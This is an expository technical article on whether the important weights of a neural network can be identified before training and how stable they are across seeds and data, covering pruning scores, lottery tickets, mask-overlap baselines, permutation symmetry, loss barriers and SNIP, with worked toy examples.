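# Whether the important weights of a neural network can be identified before training, and how stable they are across seeds and data

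## What it means for a weight to matter, and how two sets of weights are compared

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights and a large language model has billions. Researchers have known since the end of the 1980s that they can often delete more than half of the weights after training with little loss of accuracy. This raises the question of whether the important weights can be identified before training, or soon after it starts, and whether the same weights would be important if the network were trained again from a different random start or on different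 data. The answers depend on how researchers define "important" and how they compare two sets of weights, and they have made different choices on both.

Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function summarizes the network's errors on some examples as one number, with lower being better. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Each training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the examples come in random order. A run takes thousands of steps. The seed, a number the programmer gives the random number generator, fixes the run's random choices, which may include the starting weights, the order of the data, or both.

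Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero and keeping them there. A mask is a list that records which weights stay, with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight removed. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a mask that keeps 50,000 weights out of a million has a sparsity of 95%. A mask can also mark which weights training may change while the others keep their old values.

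### Three senses of "matters"

In the oldest sense, a weight matters if removing it harms the network. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) defined a weight's "saliency" as the change in the loss from deleting it.

Another test, for a whole set of weights, is to delete all the others, return the weights in the set to their values at the start of training or at an early step, and train them alone. The set matters if it reaches about the accuracy of the full network. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) calls such a set "matching". The set together with its starting values is called a winning ticket in the literature.

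In the remaining sense, which applies to fine-tuning (the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task), a weight matters if its value changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards or preferences for its outputs. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had effectively the same value afterwards. This share is called the update sparsity. It describes only the change in the weights, so a model with a very sparse update can still have no zero weights.

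A network with two weights shows how these senses differ. Its output is (w₁ + w₂)·x, the correct output is 10x, and the loss is the squared error at x = 1, which is (10 − w₁ − w₂)². Suppose training ends at w₁ = 9 and w₂ = 1, where the loss is zero. Deleting w₁ raises the loss to 81, while deleting w₂ raises it only to 1. But if the test is how well the network can be trained with only one of the weights, the two matter equally, because either can grow to 10 without the other and bring the loss back to zero.

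Suppose we now fine-tune the model on a task whose correct output is 10.04x. The gradient is the same for both weights, so each should move by 0.02. But language models commonly store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 9, bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so w₁ rounds back to 9. Near 1, they are about 0.008 apart, so w₂ becomes 1.023. Fine-tuning has therefore changed only w₂, the weight whose removal did little damage.

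In real models too, the weights that a model cannot lose may be poor ones to train. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels as "principal" the weights with the largest entries in a simplified, low-rank copy of each weight matrix. Earlier experiments had shown that modifying these weights sharply degrades a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning visibly changed fewer of the principal weights than would be expected by chance, and more of the smallest weights. The paper argues that rounding makes this pattern visible but does not cause it. When training was restricted to chosen subsets of the weights, the principal half gave the worst progress of any subset tried, whereas a subset of non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed the unrestricted run.

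A set of weights that trains well on its own is sufficient for the task, but many other sets may be sufficient too. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the weights that full fine-tuning had changed, and the model did as well as the fully fine-tuned one or slightly better. However, *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many independent random masks also succeed in reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Testing whether the choice of weights made a difference therefore requires a comparison with random sets of the same size.

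Studies differ on when a weight counts as changed. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two stored values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. A bfloat16 weight near 0.001 moves in steps of about 0.0000076, so a weight that small can change by one step and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead use a tolerance proportional to the size of the weight, tight enough that, in effect, two values count as equal only if their stored bits are identical.

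### Scores for the weights of a trained network

Deleting each weight in turn to measure the damage would take one evaluation of the loss per weight, and testing every possible set of weights is infeasible. Pruning methods therefore give each weight an importance score that is easy to compute, and keep the weights with the highest scores. The simplest score is magnitude, the weight's absolute value.

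Magnitude can mislead because the effect of a weight also depends on what it multiplies. A weight of 3 on an input that is always 0.01 contributes 0.03 to the sum; a weight of 0.5 on an input of 1 contributes 0.5. Le Cun, Denker and Solla built a score that takes this into account. They approximated the loss around the trained weights by its slope and its curvature, the curvature being the rate at which the slope itself changes. At the end of training the slope is close to zero, so that term drops out. They then left out the cross terms, which describe how the effect of deleting one weight depends on deleting another, and everything beyond the curvature. Since deleting a weight w means changing it by −w, what remains is

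saliency = ½ · h · w²

where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Computing h for all the weights costs about as much as computing the gradient. If each of the two weights just mentioned is the only one in its network and the loss is the squared error, h is twice the square of the input. The saliencies are then 0.0009 and 0.25, so the smaller weight comes out as far more important.

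In their experiment on a handwritten-digit network with 2,578 weights, deleting weights by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them by magnitude, and deleting them at random raised it far more than either. The predicted increase in loss matched the actual increase well for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights, and was too low after that. With retraining, performance stayed almost the same until about 60% of the weights had been deleted.

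The two-weight network shows one reason why such predictions fail. Its h is 2 for both weights, so the saliencies are 81 and 1, which match the true damage from deleting each weight alone. Deleting both raises the loss to 100, but the saliencies add up to only 82 because they leave out the cross term, which is 18. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) keeps the cross terms and also lets the surviving weights adjust to each deletion. Its score for a weight w is w²/(2[H⁻¹]), where H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, and [H⁻¹] is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of H.

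They tested it on a network of nine weights trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and their own method each selected a different weight to delete. The network pruned by their method could still solve the problem, but the other two could not, even after further training. With other starting weights, the simpler scores sometimes identified the correct weight. The damage from deleting a weight depends heavily on whether the remaining weights may adjust. In the two-weight example, deleting w₁ raises the loss by 81 if w₂ must stay at 1, but does not raise it if w₂ may move to 10.

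The full Hessian has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, too many to handle for a large network, and magnitude is still widely used. In *One Loop, Two Gains*, Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026) removed 95% of an image classifier's weights by magnitude over repeated rounds of training. The pruned network reached 52.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image set with a limited number of labels, compared with 52.5% for the full network. Magnitude alone works less well on large language models at high sparsity, and newer scores also account for the inputs each weight multiplies.

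### What can differ between two runs

Two training runs of the same network commonly differ in their starting weights, the order of the data, the dataset itself or the length of training, and each difference can change the mask. Random alterations of the examples, such as cropping or flipping an image, usually count as part of data order. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) notes that the result of standard pruning depends on both the starting weights and the seed that shuffles the data. The starting weights matter, according to the paper, because a weight that starts out much smaller than the others will probably still be small after training, especially in a large network with a small learning rate. Two runs from the same start may therefore keep many of the same weights simply because those weights were large from the beginning.

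What a new seed changes also depends on the experiment. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) compares networks trained from different starting weights and with different batch orders. In fine-tuning, every run starts from the same pretrained weights, and a new seed changes the order of the data and perhaps the text that the model generates during training. "Stable across seeds" is therefore a much stronger claim when the starting weights differ than when every run shares them.

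### Overlap, and how much of it chance would give

Suppose one mask keeps the set of weights A and another keeps the set B. The overlap is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in A. Jaccard similarity is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which the masks differ, often given as a share of all weights.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance alone would produce. If two random masks, A and B, each keep 100,000 weights out of a million, every weight in A has a 10% chance of also being in B. The masks therefore share about 10,000 weights, an overlap of 10%. Together they cover about 190,000 weights, so their Jaccard similarity is about 10,000/190,000, or 0.053. In general, two random masks that each keep a share p of the weights have an expected overlap of p and a Jaccard similarity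 of about p/(2 − p). If they keep different shares, p and q, the Jaccard similarity is about pq/(p + q − pq), the formula that Zhu and colleagues use.

Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, take the baseline from the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the spread around the average. In the example, the standard deviation is only about 90 weights. An overlap of 10.5% would therefore be more than five standard deviations above chance, but the masks would still be almost unrelated for practical purposes. In networks of this size, even a small excess over chance can be statistically significant, so the size of the excess is more informative than its significance.

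Hamming distance is the least informative of the three at high sparsity. The two random masks differ at 180,000 positions, so they agree on 82% of the weights, almost all of which both masks removed. Two masks with no kept weight in common would still agree on 80%. Tscheschner and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity because it leaves out the weights that both masks removed.

When two masks differ in size, the weights they share make up a different fraction of each. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned one model on two datasets; one run changed 36.7% of the weights and the other 14.6%. The weights changed in both runs made up 26.7% of the larger set and 67.1% of the smaller. Chance alone would give 14.6% and 36.7%, so both overlaps are about 1.8 times the chance level.

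A chance baseline for the whole network can also be wrong because masks can keep different fractions of different layers. Suppose a network has a million weights, 100,000 of them in one layer, and two masks each keep 50,000 weights in that layer and 50,000 in the rest, or 10% overall. Random choice within each part gives an expected 50,000 × 50,000 / 100,000 = 25,000 shared weights in the layer and 50,000 × 50,000 / 900,000, or about 2,800, in the rest. The expected overlap is therefore about 28% of the kept weights, not 10%, even though the masks match only in how many weights they keep in each part.

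| Two masks that each keep 100,000 of 1,000,000 weights | Overlap | Jaccard similarity | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| Random, with the uneven layers above | 28% | 0.16 | 14% |
| Random, spread evenly | 10% | 0.053 | 18% |
| No kept weight in common | 0% | 0 | 20% |

The remedy is to compute the baseline layer by layer, as Grosse and Backes do. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same pretrained model but used different datasets and algorithms. In one type of weight matrix in the thirteenth block of layers, the changed weights had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.58, but chance would have given 0.43 because each run had changed so many weights there. Even a per-layer baseline may be too low. Zhu and colleagues also found that the changes fall in bands along rows or columns of a matrix, and two masks that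 favour the same rows will overlap more than random masks do, even if their choices of weights within those rows are unrelated.

Tscheschner and colleagues, by contrast, calculate chance overlap as if all the network's weights were in one pool. At 95% sparsity, their formula gives a chance Jaccard similarity of 0.026. They observed roughly ten times that between runs with the same starting weights but different examples selected for labelling. Part of the gap could arise because some layers keep a larger fraction of their weights than others. In the example above, such differences tripled the chance value, so they would have to be considerably larger to explain the whole gap.

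### Permutation symmetry

All of these measures compare weights by position, which can be arbitrary. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden neurons, each of which multiplies x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the two weights are 1 and −1, and the network outputs the sum of the two neurons, it computes the absolute value of x. Swapping the neurons, along with their outgoing weights, changes the order of the incoming weights to −1 and 1, but every output stays the same. In general, reordering the neurons of a hidden layer together with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry.

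If the inputs are always positive, the neuron with the weight −1 has no effect, and a sensible method prunes it. The mask then keeps the first neuron's weights in the original network and the second neuron's weights in the swapped copy. The two masks don't overlap, but the pruned networks compute the same function. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, use a similar illustration with two weights to explain why a mask found from one random start works poorly from another unless the mask is reordered first.

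A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the counts for different layers multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The seed determines which arrangement a run ends in. If two networks start from different weights, a chance-level overlap between their important weights therefore does not show that those weights differ by more than neuron order, since neuron 7 in one network may do the same job as neuron 212 in the other.

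### The loss barrier

A comparison that does not use masks at all is to move in a straight line from one trained network to the other and watch the loss. If A and B are the two lists of weights and L is the loss, the points on the line are (1 − λ)A + λB, with λ running from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

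Two networks are linearly connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues apply the same formula to the error rate at 30 evenly spaced points, and treat a barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier. Adnan and colleagues subtract a weighted average of the two networks' losses, which gives the same result when those losses are equal.

A barrier can arise between two networks that compute the same function, as it does between the absolute-value network and its swapped copy. Halfway between them, both incoming weights are 0, because 1 and −1 average to 0, so the output is 0 for every input. On inputs of 1 and −1, the squared-error loss is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, which gives a barrier of 1. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that in large networks, too, the line between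 two reordered versions of one trained network tends to cross a high barrier. Researchers therefore often reorder the neurons of one network to match the other before measuring the barrier. Reordering may not always be necessary, since *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening the networks steadily improves the blended network until it matches the originals without reordering.

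The barrier records only the worst point on the line. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy near the ends can exceed that of the trained networks, by about 0.18 percentage points on average for wide image classifiers whose neurons had been matched. A barrier of zero also doesn't mean that two networks have the same important weights. In the two-weight network from the beginning, the solutions (9, 1) and (1, 9) are linearly connected, because w₁ + w₂ equals 10 all along the line between them. Pruning the smaller weight keeps w₁ in the first solution and w₂ in the second, so the kept weights have zero overlap.

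## Finding the important weights by training first

The usual way to find a small set of weights that trains well on its own is to train the whole network, keep the weights that end up largest, and reset them to their starting values. Frankle and Carbin (2018) introduced this method in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* as evidence for their hypothesis that a randomly initialized network already contains a much smaller set of weights that, trained alone from the same starting values, reaches the full network's accuracy in no more steps. The hypothesis is only that at least one such set exists, which leaves open whether there are many and whether one can be found without training.

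### Iterative magnitude pruning

The method, known as iterative magnitude pruning, works in rounds:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the surviving weights with the smallest absolute values, typically 20% of them, and hold them at zero from then on.
4. Reset all the others to their saved values and return to step 2.

After n rounds the network keeps 0.8ⁿ of its weights:

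| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights left | 80% | 64% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 21.0% | 10.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

In September 2026, Tscheschner and colleagues still described this method as the primary way to find tickets. They use "winning ticket" only for the sparsest network in the series that matches the full network within a set margin.

In the two-weight network described earlier, starting values of 8.5 and 0.5 would train to 9 and 1, because both weights receive the same gradient. A round that removes half the weights would delete w₂, reset w₁ to 8.5 and train it alone to 10, where the loss is zero, so w₁ would count as a winning ticket. But either weight would reach zero loss if trained alone from any starting value. Without controls, finding a winning ticket is therefore weak evidence that the chosen weight or its starting value is important.

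Each round of iterative pruning is a complete training run. In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (NeurIPS 2021), Ma, Yuan and colleagues count 11 rounds of 160 epochs (passes through the training data), or 1,760 epochs, to remove about 90% of the weights. One-shot pruning, which trains once and removes all the unwanted weights at once, takes far less compute. Frankle and Carbin found that it produces tickets too, but that iterative pruning preserved accuracy in smaller networks. Resetting the weights after every round also worked better than continuing to train the remaining weights and resetting them only at the end.

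### The original experiments

Frankle and Carbin first trained a network of 266,000 weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and repeated the whole procedure five times. With 21% of the weights left, the network reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out examples) 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and its accuracy didn't fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% were left. The gains were larger for three convolutional networks, which slide small filters of weights across an image. These networks had between 1.7 and 4.3 million weights and were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their best tickets beat the full networks' accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and all three stayed above the original accuracy as long as more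 than 2% of the weights remained.

The main control kept each ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights, three times per ticket. On MNIST, the networks with new weights fell below the full network's accuracy when 21.1% of the weights remained, whereas the tickets did so only at 2.9%. The convolutional networks also lost accuracy much sooner with new weights, although two of them maintained or even improved their accuracy under moderate pruning.

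The method failed on two deeper networks, a 20-layer residual network and VGG-19 (a convolutional network with 20 million weights), at the usual learning rate of 0.1. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. At 0.01, the residual network yielded tickets, but their accuracy was only 89.5%, compared with 90.5% for the full network trained at 0.1. Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, closed this gap. It allowed VGG-19 to match its full accuracy with as few as 1.5% of its weights, and the residual network to produce tickets at a rate of 0.03, though still not at 0.1.

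These experiments show that a good set of weights exists at initialization, but finding it took training. In the later layers of the MNIST network, the weights that survived pruning had tended to start out large, so Frankle and Carbin tried removing the smallest weights before any training. The resulting network did worse than one using the ticket's mask with fresh starting weights. A weight's starting size therefore helps predict whether it will survive, but not well enough to replace training. The surviving weights also moved further during training than the others, so they did not simply start near their final values.

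Later methods have reduced the number of training runs. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) removes weights gradually during a single run and reports better accuracy than the iterative procedure. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) treats choosing the mask near the start of training as an optimization problem. One effective objective is to keep the sparse network's outputs close to the full network's. Both methods need less computation than the iterative procedure, but neither identifies the mask from the starting weights alone.

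### What a ticket consists of

A ticket's success might be due to the positions of its weights, the share of weights it keeps in each layer, the signs of the starting values or their exact sizes. Frankle and Carbin found evidence against positions in their convolutional networks, where ticket masks with new random starting values did no better than random masks with the same number of weights. On MNIST, the ticket masks beat random ones. They suggest that this is because the digits sit in the middle of the image, so connections from the edge pixels are of little use.

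The exact sizes of the starting weights do not seem to be essential either. On the MNIST network, adding random noise half as large as the typical starting weight barely changed the tickets' accuracy. Even with noise three times as large as the typical starting weight, the tickets did better than they did with fresh weights.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, traced much of the effect to the signs of the starting weights. They reset the surviving weights of the MNIST network and the three small convolutional networks in three ways: to fresh random values, to the original values shuffled within each layer, and to a constant size for the whole layer. None of these trained as well as the original ticket. All three improved when each weight kept its original sign, and the constant size then worked as well as the original values.

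They also noticed that a mask changes the network before any retraining. Suppose one weight shrinks during training from 0.10 to 0.02 while another grows from 0.10 to 0.30. Pruning sets the first to zero, which is the direction training was moving it, and resetting returns the second to 0.10. Applying the mask therefore makes some of the changes that training would make. Two results support this. Holding the removed weights at their starting values instead of at zero usually made the networks worse. Zeroing only the removed weights that had shrunk, and holding the other removed weights at their starting values, worked at least as well as normal pruning.

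If masking is a kind of training, a mask might make a network work without training its weights. An untrained network classifies about 10% of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images correctly. Zhou and colleagues kept the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign, and returned them to their starting values. Accuracy rose to 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the starting values with constants of the same sign raised it to 86% and 41%. They then froze the weights and used gradient descent to learn the mask, rescaling each layer for the number of weights kept. The best results were 98.0% on MNIST and 76.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for training the weights of the same networks.

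A mask can therefore hold nearly everything these small networks learn. But the training data determined every mask, either through the trained weights or through direct optimization. Researchers later proved that large enough random networks contain good subnetworks, but the proof does not make those subnetworks easier to find.

*Find A Winning Sign* (2025) also relies on the signs of the weights, but takes them from the end of training rather than the start. The paper combines a trained sparse network's mask and signs with the trained settings of its normalization layers, which rescale the values passing between layers. This combination could transfer the sparse network's potential to any random starting weights, and a modified method reduces the dependence on the trained normalization settings. The signs, like the mask, must still be learned by training first, and the paper describes finding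 a winning ticket as an open problem.

The share of weights kept in each layer can be as important as their positions. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, separated the two. A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution for each weight, here a mean and a standard deviation, instead of one number. They pruned Bayesian and ordinary versions of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 over 20 rounds, down to about 1.2% of the weights. Two were convolutional (ResNet-18 and VGG-11). The third, ViT-tiny, was a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how strongly each patch should draw on the others. They then retrained each ticket after one of four changes:

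| What changed | Positions | Share kept per layer | Starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh weights | Same | Same | New |
| Mask shuffled within each layer | New | Same | Same |
| Random mask, equal share in every layer | New | Equalized | Same |
| Mask shuffled across the whole network | New | New | Same |

The unaltered tickets always did best. In the convolutional networks, fresh weights and shuffling within layers both came close, but the two changes that altered the share of weights each layer keeps removed the ticket's advantage. So most of the benefit seems to come from how many weights each layer keeps. Fresh weights did slightly better than shuffling within layers, which suggests that the positions of the kept weights also help somewhat.

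ViT-tiny, by contrast, lost a lot of accuracy under any of the four changes, so it needed both the mask and the original starting weights. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks have assumptions about images built into their structure, which a transformer must learn. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), a study of toy networks, likewise concludes that a ticket includes both a mask and its initial values.

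The ViT-tiny results are not yet enough to generalize to all transformers. Practitioners usually pretrain vision transformers on much larger datasets than CIFAR-10, and the study's error bars for its Bayesian networks come from repeated predictions, not from repeated training with new seeds. Even where layer shares account for nearly all of the effect, Kuhn and colleagues knew those shares only because they had already run the iterative procedure.

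### Learning rate and training length

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, questioned whether pruning identifies important weights. Most of their experiments removed whole channels, the groups of weights that each produce one filtered version of the image. They found that the smaller network did at least as well with fresh random weights as with the weights it inherited from the large one. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.9% accuracy from a fresh start and 72.3% with inherited weights. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) attributed the inherited weights' worse results to a poor learning-rate schedule during fine-tuning. With longer fine-tuning at a decaying learning rate, the inherited weights did better than the fresh ones.

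Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they removed individual weights, as is done to find tickets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pruned networks trained from fresh weights usually did about as well as those that inherited their weights. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 74.9% accuracy from fresh weights and 76.1% from inherited ones.

They then tested tickets directly, keeping the mask fixed and changing only the starting values. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies after one-shot removal of 80% of the weights:

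| Network and initial learning rate | Full network | Original starting values | Fresh starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 0.01 | 92.7% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| ResNet-50, 0.01 | 91.1% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-50, 0.1 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The original starting values helped only at the low learning rate, which gave worse networks overall. Frankle and Carbin accepted this result for VGG-19 with up to 80% of the weights removed, but argued that the starting values do matter when more are removed. Their VGG-19 tickets, trained with warmup, kept their accuracy with 98.5% of the weights removed, while the same masks with newly initialized weights were much less accurate.

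This dispute is about starting values. All the fresh-weight networks in the table used a mask from a trained network, so they don't show that one could choose the mask without training. Liu and colleagues compared pruned networks with networks that had weights removed uniformly at random, training both from scratch. For VGG networks, the pruned version was much more efficient. Most of its advantage remained when they copied only the average pattern of kept weights from each stage of the network, even when they moved that pattern from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. For some residual and densely connected networks, the pruned version was no better than the uniform one, perhaps because pruning had removed a similar share of weights at every stage. This agrees with Kuhn and colleagues' later shuffling results for convolutional networks.

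Ma and colleagues added that many winning tickets had been compared with undertrained full networks. They retrained the residual network from Frankle and Carbin's experiments at a learning rate of 0.005 and removed 91.4% of its weights. After 78 epochs, the full network reached 88.0% accuracy, the ticket 87.1% and the same mask with fresh weights 80.3%. After 160 epochs, the figures were 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%, so the ticket's shortfall grew from 0.9 to 2.2 points. A full network trained for 160 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 reached 92.3%.

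They therefore proposed a stricter test. On CIFAR-10, a "jackpot" ticket must come within 0.5 points of the full network's best accuracy at any learning rate and beat the same mask with fresh weights by more than 0.5 points. It must also clearly beat a small dense network with the same number of weights. Across image classifiers with 0.27 to 25.6 million weights, no ticket clearly passed, though MobileNet-v1 was borderline at 83.2% sparsity. Weaker "secondary prize" tickets, which match only a full network trained at the same low learning rate, were common on small datasets but absent on ImageNet.

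The strict test rules out a ticket if the pruned network does equally well when trained from fresh initial weights. VGG-16 failed for this reason at 91.4% sparsity, although the pruned network matched the full one. That case is still a success for identifying which weights to keep, because the mask worked without the original starting values. The test also covers only tickets reset to the beginning of training, and Ma and colleagues found that resetting to a slightly later step consistently improved accuracy.

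To explain the effect of the learning rate, they compared the largest 10% of a ticket's starting weights with the largest 10% of the same weights after the full network was trained. Chance would give an overlap of 10%. At low learning rates the overlap was higher, so weights that started large tended to stay large, and the original starting values resembled the trained network in a way that fresh values did not. At high learning rates, both the resemblance and the advantage of the original values disappeared.

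### How tickets lead back to an earlier solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, found that training a ticket largely recovers the pruned network it came from. They took the mask from a trained and pruned network, applied it to that network's own early weights (the ticket) and to fresh random weights, and trained both versions. They obtained their masks by pruning gradually during one run, not by iterative pruning with resets. On MNIST, the tickets started at an average distance of 13.6 from the pruned network, compared with 17.5 for the fresh versions, and ended more than three times nearer to it than the fresh versions did. A straight line from a trained ticket to the pruned network crossed no loss barrier, but the line from a trained fresh network did.

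The tickets' predictions were also unusually close to the pruned network's. On ImageNet, with 80% of a ResNet-50's weights removed, the tickets gave a different answer from the pruned network on 9.4% of the images. Networks with the same mask but fresh weights differed on 20.3%, and pruned networks of equal accuracy from other random starts differed on 16.2%. Combining the predictions of five tickets therefore added only 0.5 points to their accuracy, while combining those of five networks with fresh weights added 2.9.

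This weakens the idea that a ticket's weights are especially good at learning. The mask and the early weights together lead training to a solution that the full network has already found, and the same mask may be of little use for reaching a different one. In the ImageNet experiment, fresh weights scored 71.2%, compared with 75.7% for the tickets. Part of that gap may come from neuron order, which Adnan and colleagues tested by reordering the mask to match the new starting weights.

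Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied how iterative pruning passes this information from one round to the next. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, resetting the weights to their values at an early step of training. A mask restricts the network to weight settings in which all the removed weights are zero. At higher sparsities, a round succeeded only when some of these settings lay in the low-error region around the previous round's solution, with no error barrier in between. When the restricted network could no longer match the full one, a barrier also appeared between successive solutions. On this account, the mask specifies which weight positions to keep so that training can still reach a good solution.

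Training must then find that solution again from the early weights. Paul and colleagues tested whether it would by adding random changes to the early weights, as large as the change made by pruning. Wherever iterative pruning worked, the altered network still trained to a solution linearly connected to the original one. Successive solutions were also linearly connected, but on ImageNet they found barriers between the earliest and the last of the matching networks. Adnan and colleagues showed in 2025 that the sparse solution remains linearly connected to the dense one once the blended networks are corrected for "variance collapse", a shrinking of the spread of their neurons' outputs.

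The same geometry explains why pruning has to be gradual. Near a trained solution, the error is roughly a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. If λᵢ is the curvature in direction i, one can move a distance rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) before the error rises by ε. Suppose D weights remain and pruning moves the network a distance R. For a random choice of weights, Paul and colleagues' condition implies that the largest share f that one can remove in a round, while keeping a good solution within reach, is about

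f = (1/D) · Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

The limit is one half if every rᵢ equals R, and one tenth if pruning moves the network three times as far. The formula was good at predicting when random pruning would fail, but magnitude pruning could sometimes go slightly beyond the limit. Small weights tend to lie in the shallow directions, so removing them does less harm than the distance alone would suggest. The bowl also becomes steeper as the network gets sparser, which lowers the limit from round to round.

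Retraining makes the next round possible by producing a new supply of small weights. This works if the weights are reset first, or if they are kept and the learning-rate schedule is restarted. Continuing to train at the final low rate leaves fewer small weights, so the next cut moves the network too far. Paul and colleagues adjusted the share of weights removed in each round to what the error surface allowed, and pruned a CIFAR-100 network in 7 rounds to a sparsity that normally takes 11.

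## Scoring weights before training

If a quick calculation on the starting weights could identify a winning ticket, nobody would need to train the full network first. Frankle and Carbin found that a weight's starting magnitude alone is not enough to identify one, so later methods score each weight by its effect on the rest of the network. The best known are SNIP (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2019), GraSP (2020) and SynFlow (2020). All three aim to find a set of weights that trains to high accuracy on its own.

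### SNIP

Attach to each weight w a switch c, equal to 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is removed. SNIP measures how fast the loss changes as the switch begins to turn off. That rate is the weight times its gradient g, and the score ignores the sign:

SNIP score = |g · w|

Optimal Brain Damage could ignore the slope of the loss because the slope is close to zero after training. Before training the slope is large, so SNIP uses it to score the weights and ignores the curvature. The calculation needs the starting weights and one batch of labelled examples. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), which tested all three methods, used ten random examples from each class. After scoring, SNIP removes the lowest-scoring weights in the whole network in a single step.

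For example, a network with two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, might start with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and use half the squared error as its loss. For the input (1, 3) with target 1, the output is −0.1 and the error is −1.1. The gradient is the error times each input, or (−1.1, −3.3). Multiplying each gradient by its weight and taking the absolute value gives scores of 0.55 and 0.66. For the input (3, 1), also with target 1, the output is 1.3, the gradient is (0.9, 0.3) and the scores are 0.45 and 0.06. If SNIP kept one weight, it would keep w₂ when scored on only the first example and w₁ when scored on only the second.

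| Example | Weight | SNIP score | Actual change in loss if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | w₁ | 0.55 | +0.675 |
| (1, 3) | w₂ | 0.66 | −0.480 |
| (3, 1) | w₁ | 0.45 | +0.675 |
| (3, 1) | w₂ | 0.06 | +0.080 |

On the first example, w₂ gets the higher score, although deleting it would lower the loss. This is deliberate, since Lee and colleagues argued that a weight with a strong effect in either direction should stay so that training can adjust it. The score of w₁ on the second example, however, is an approximation error. The slope is accurate only for small changes, and deleting a weight is a large one. The slope predicts that deleting w₁ will lower the loss by 0.45, but the loss rises by 0.675.

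With both examples in the batch, the average gradient is (−0.1, −1.5) and the scores are 0.05 and 0.30, so w₂ ranks higher. Training on both examples halves w₁ and changes the sign of w₂, ending at w₁ = w₂ = 0.25, where both errors are zero. Neither ranking predicted that the weights would end up the same size.

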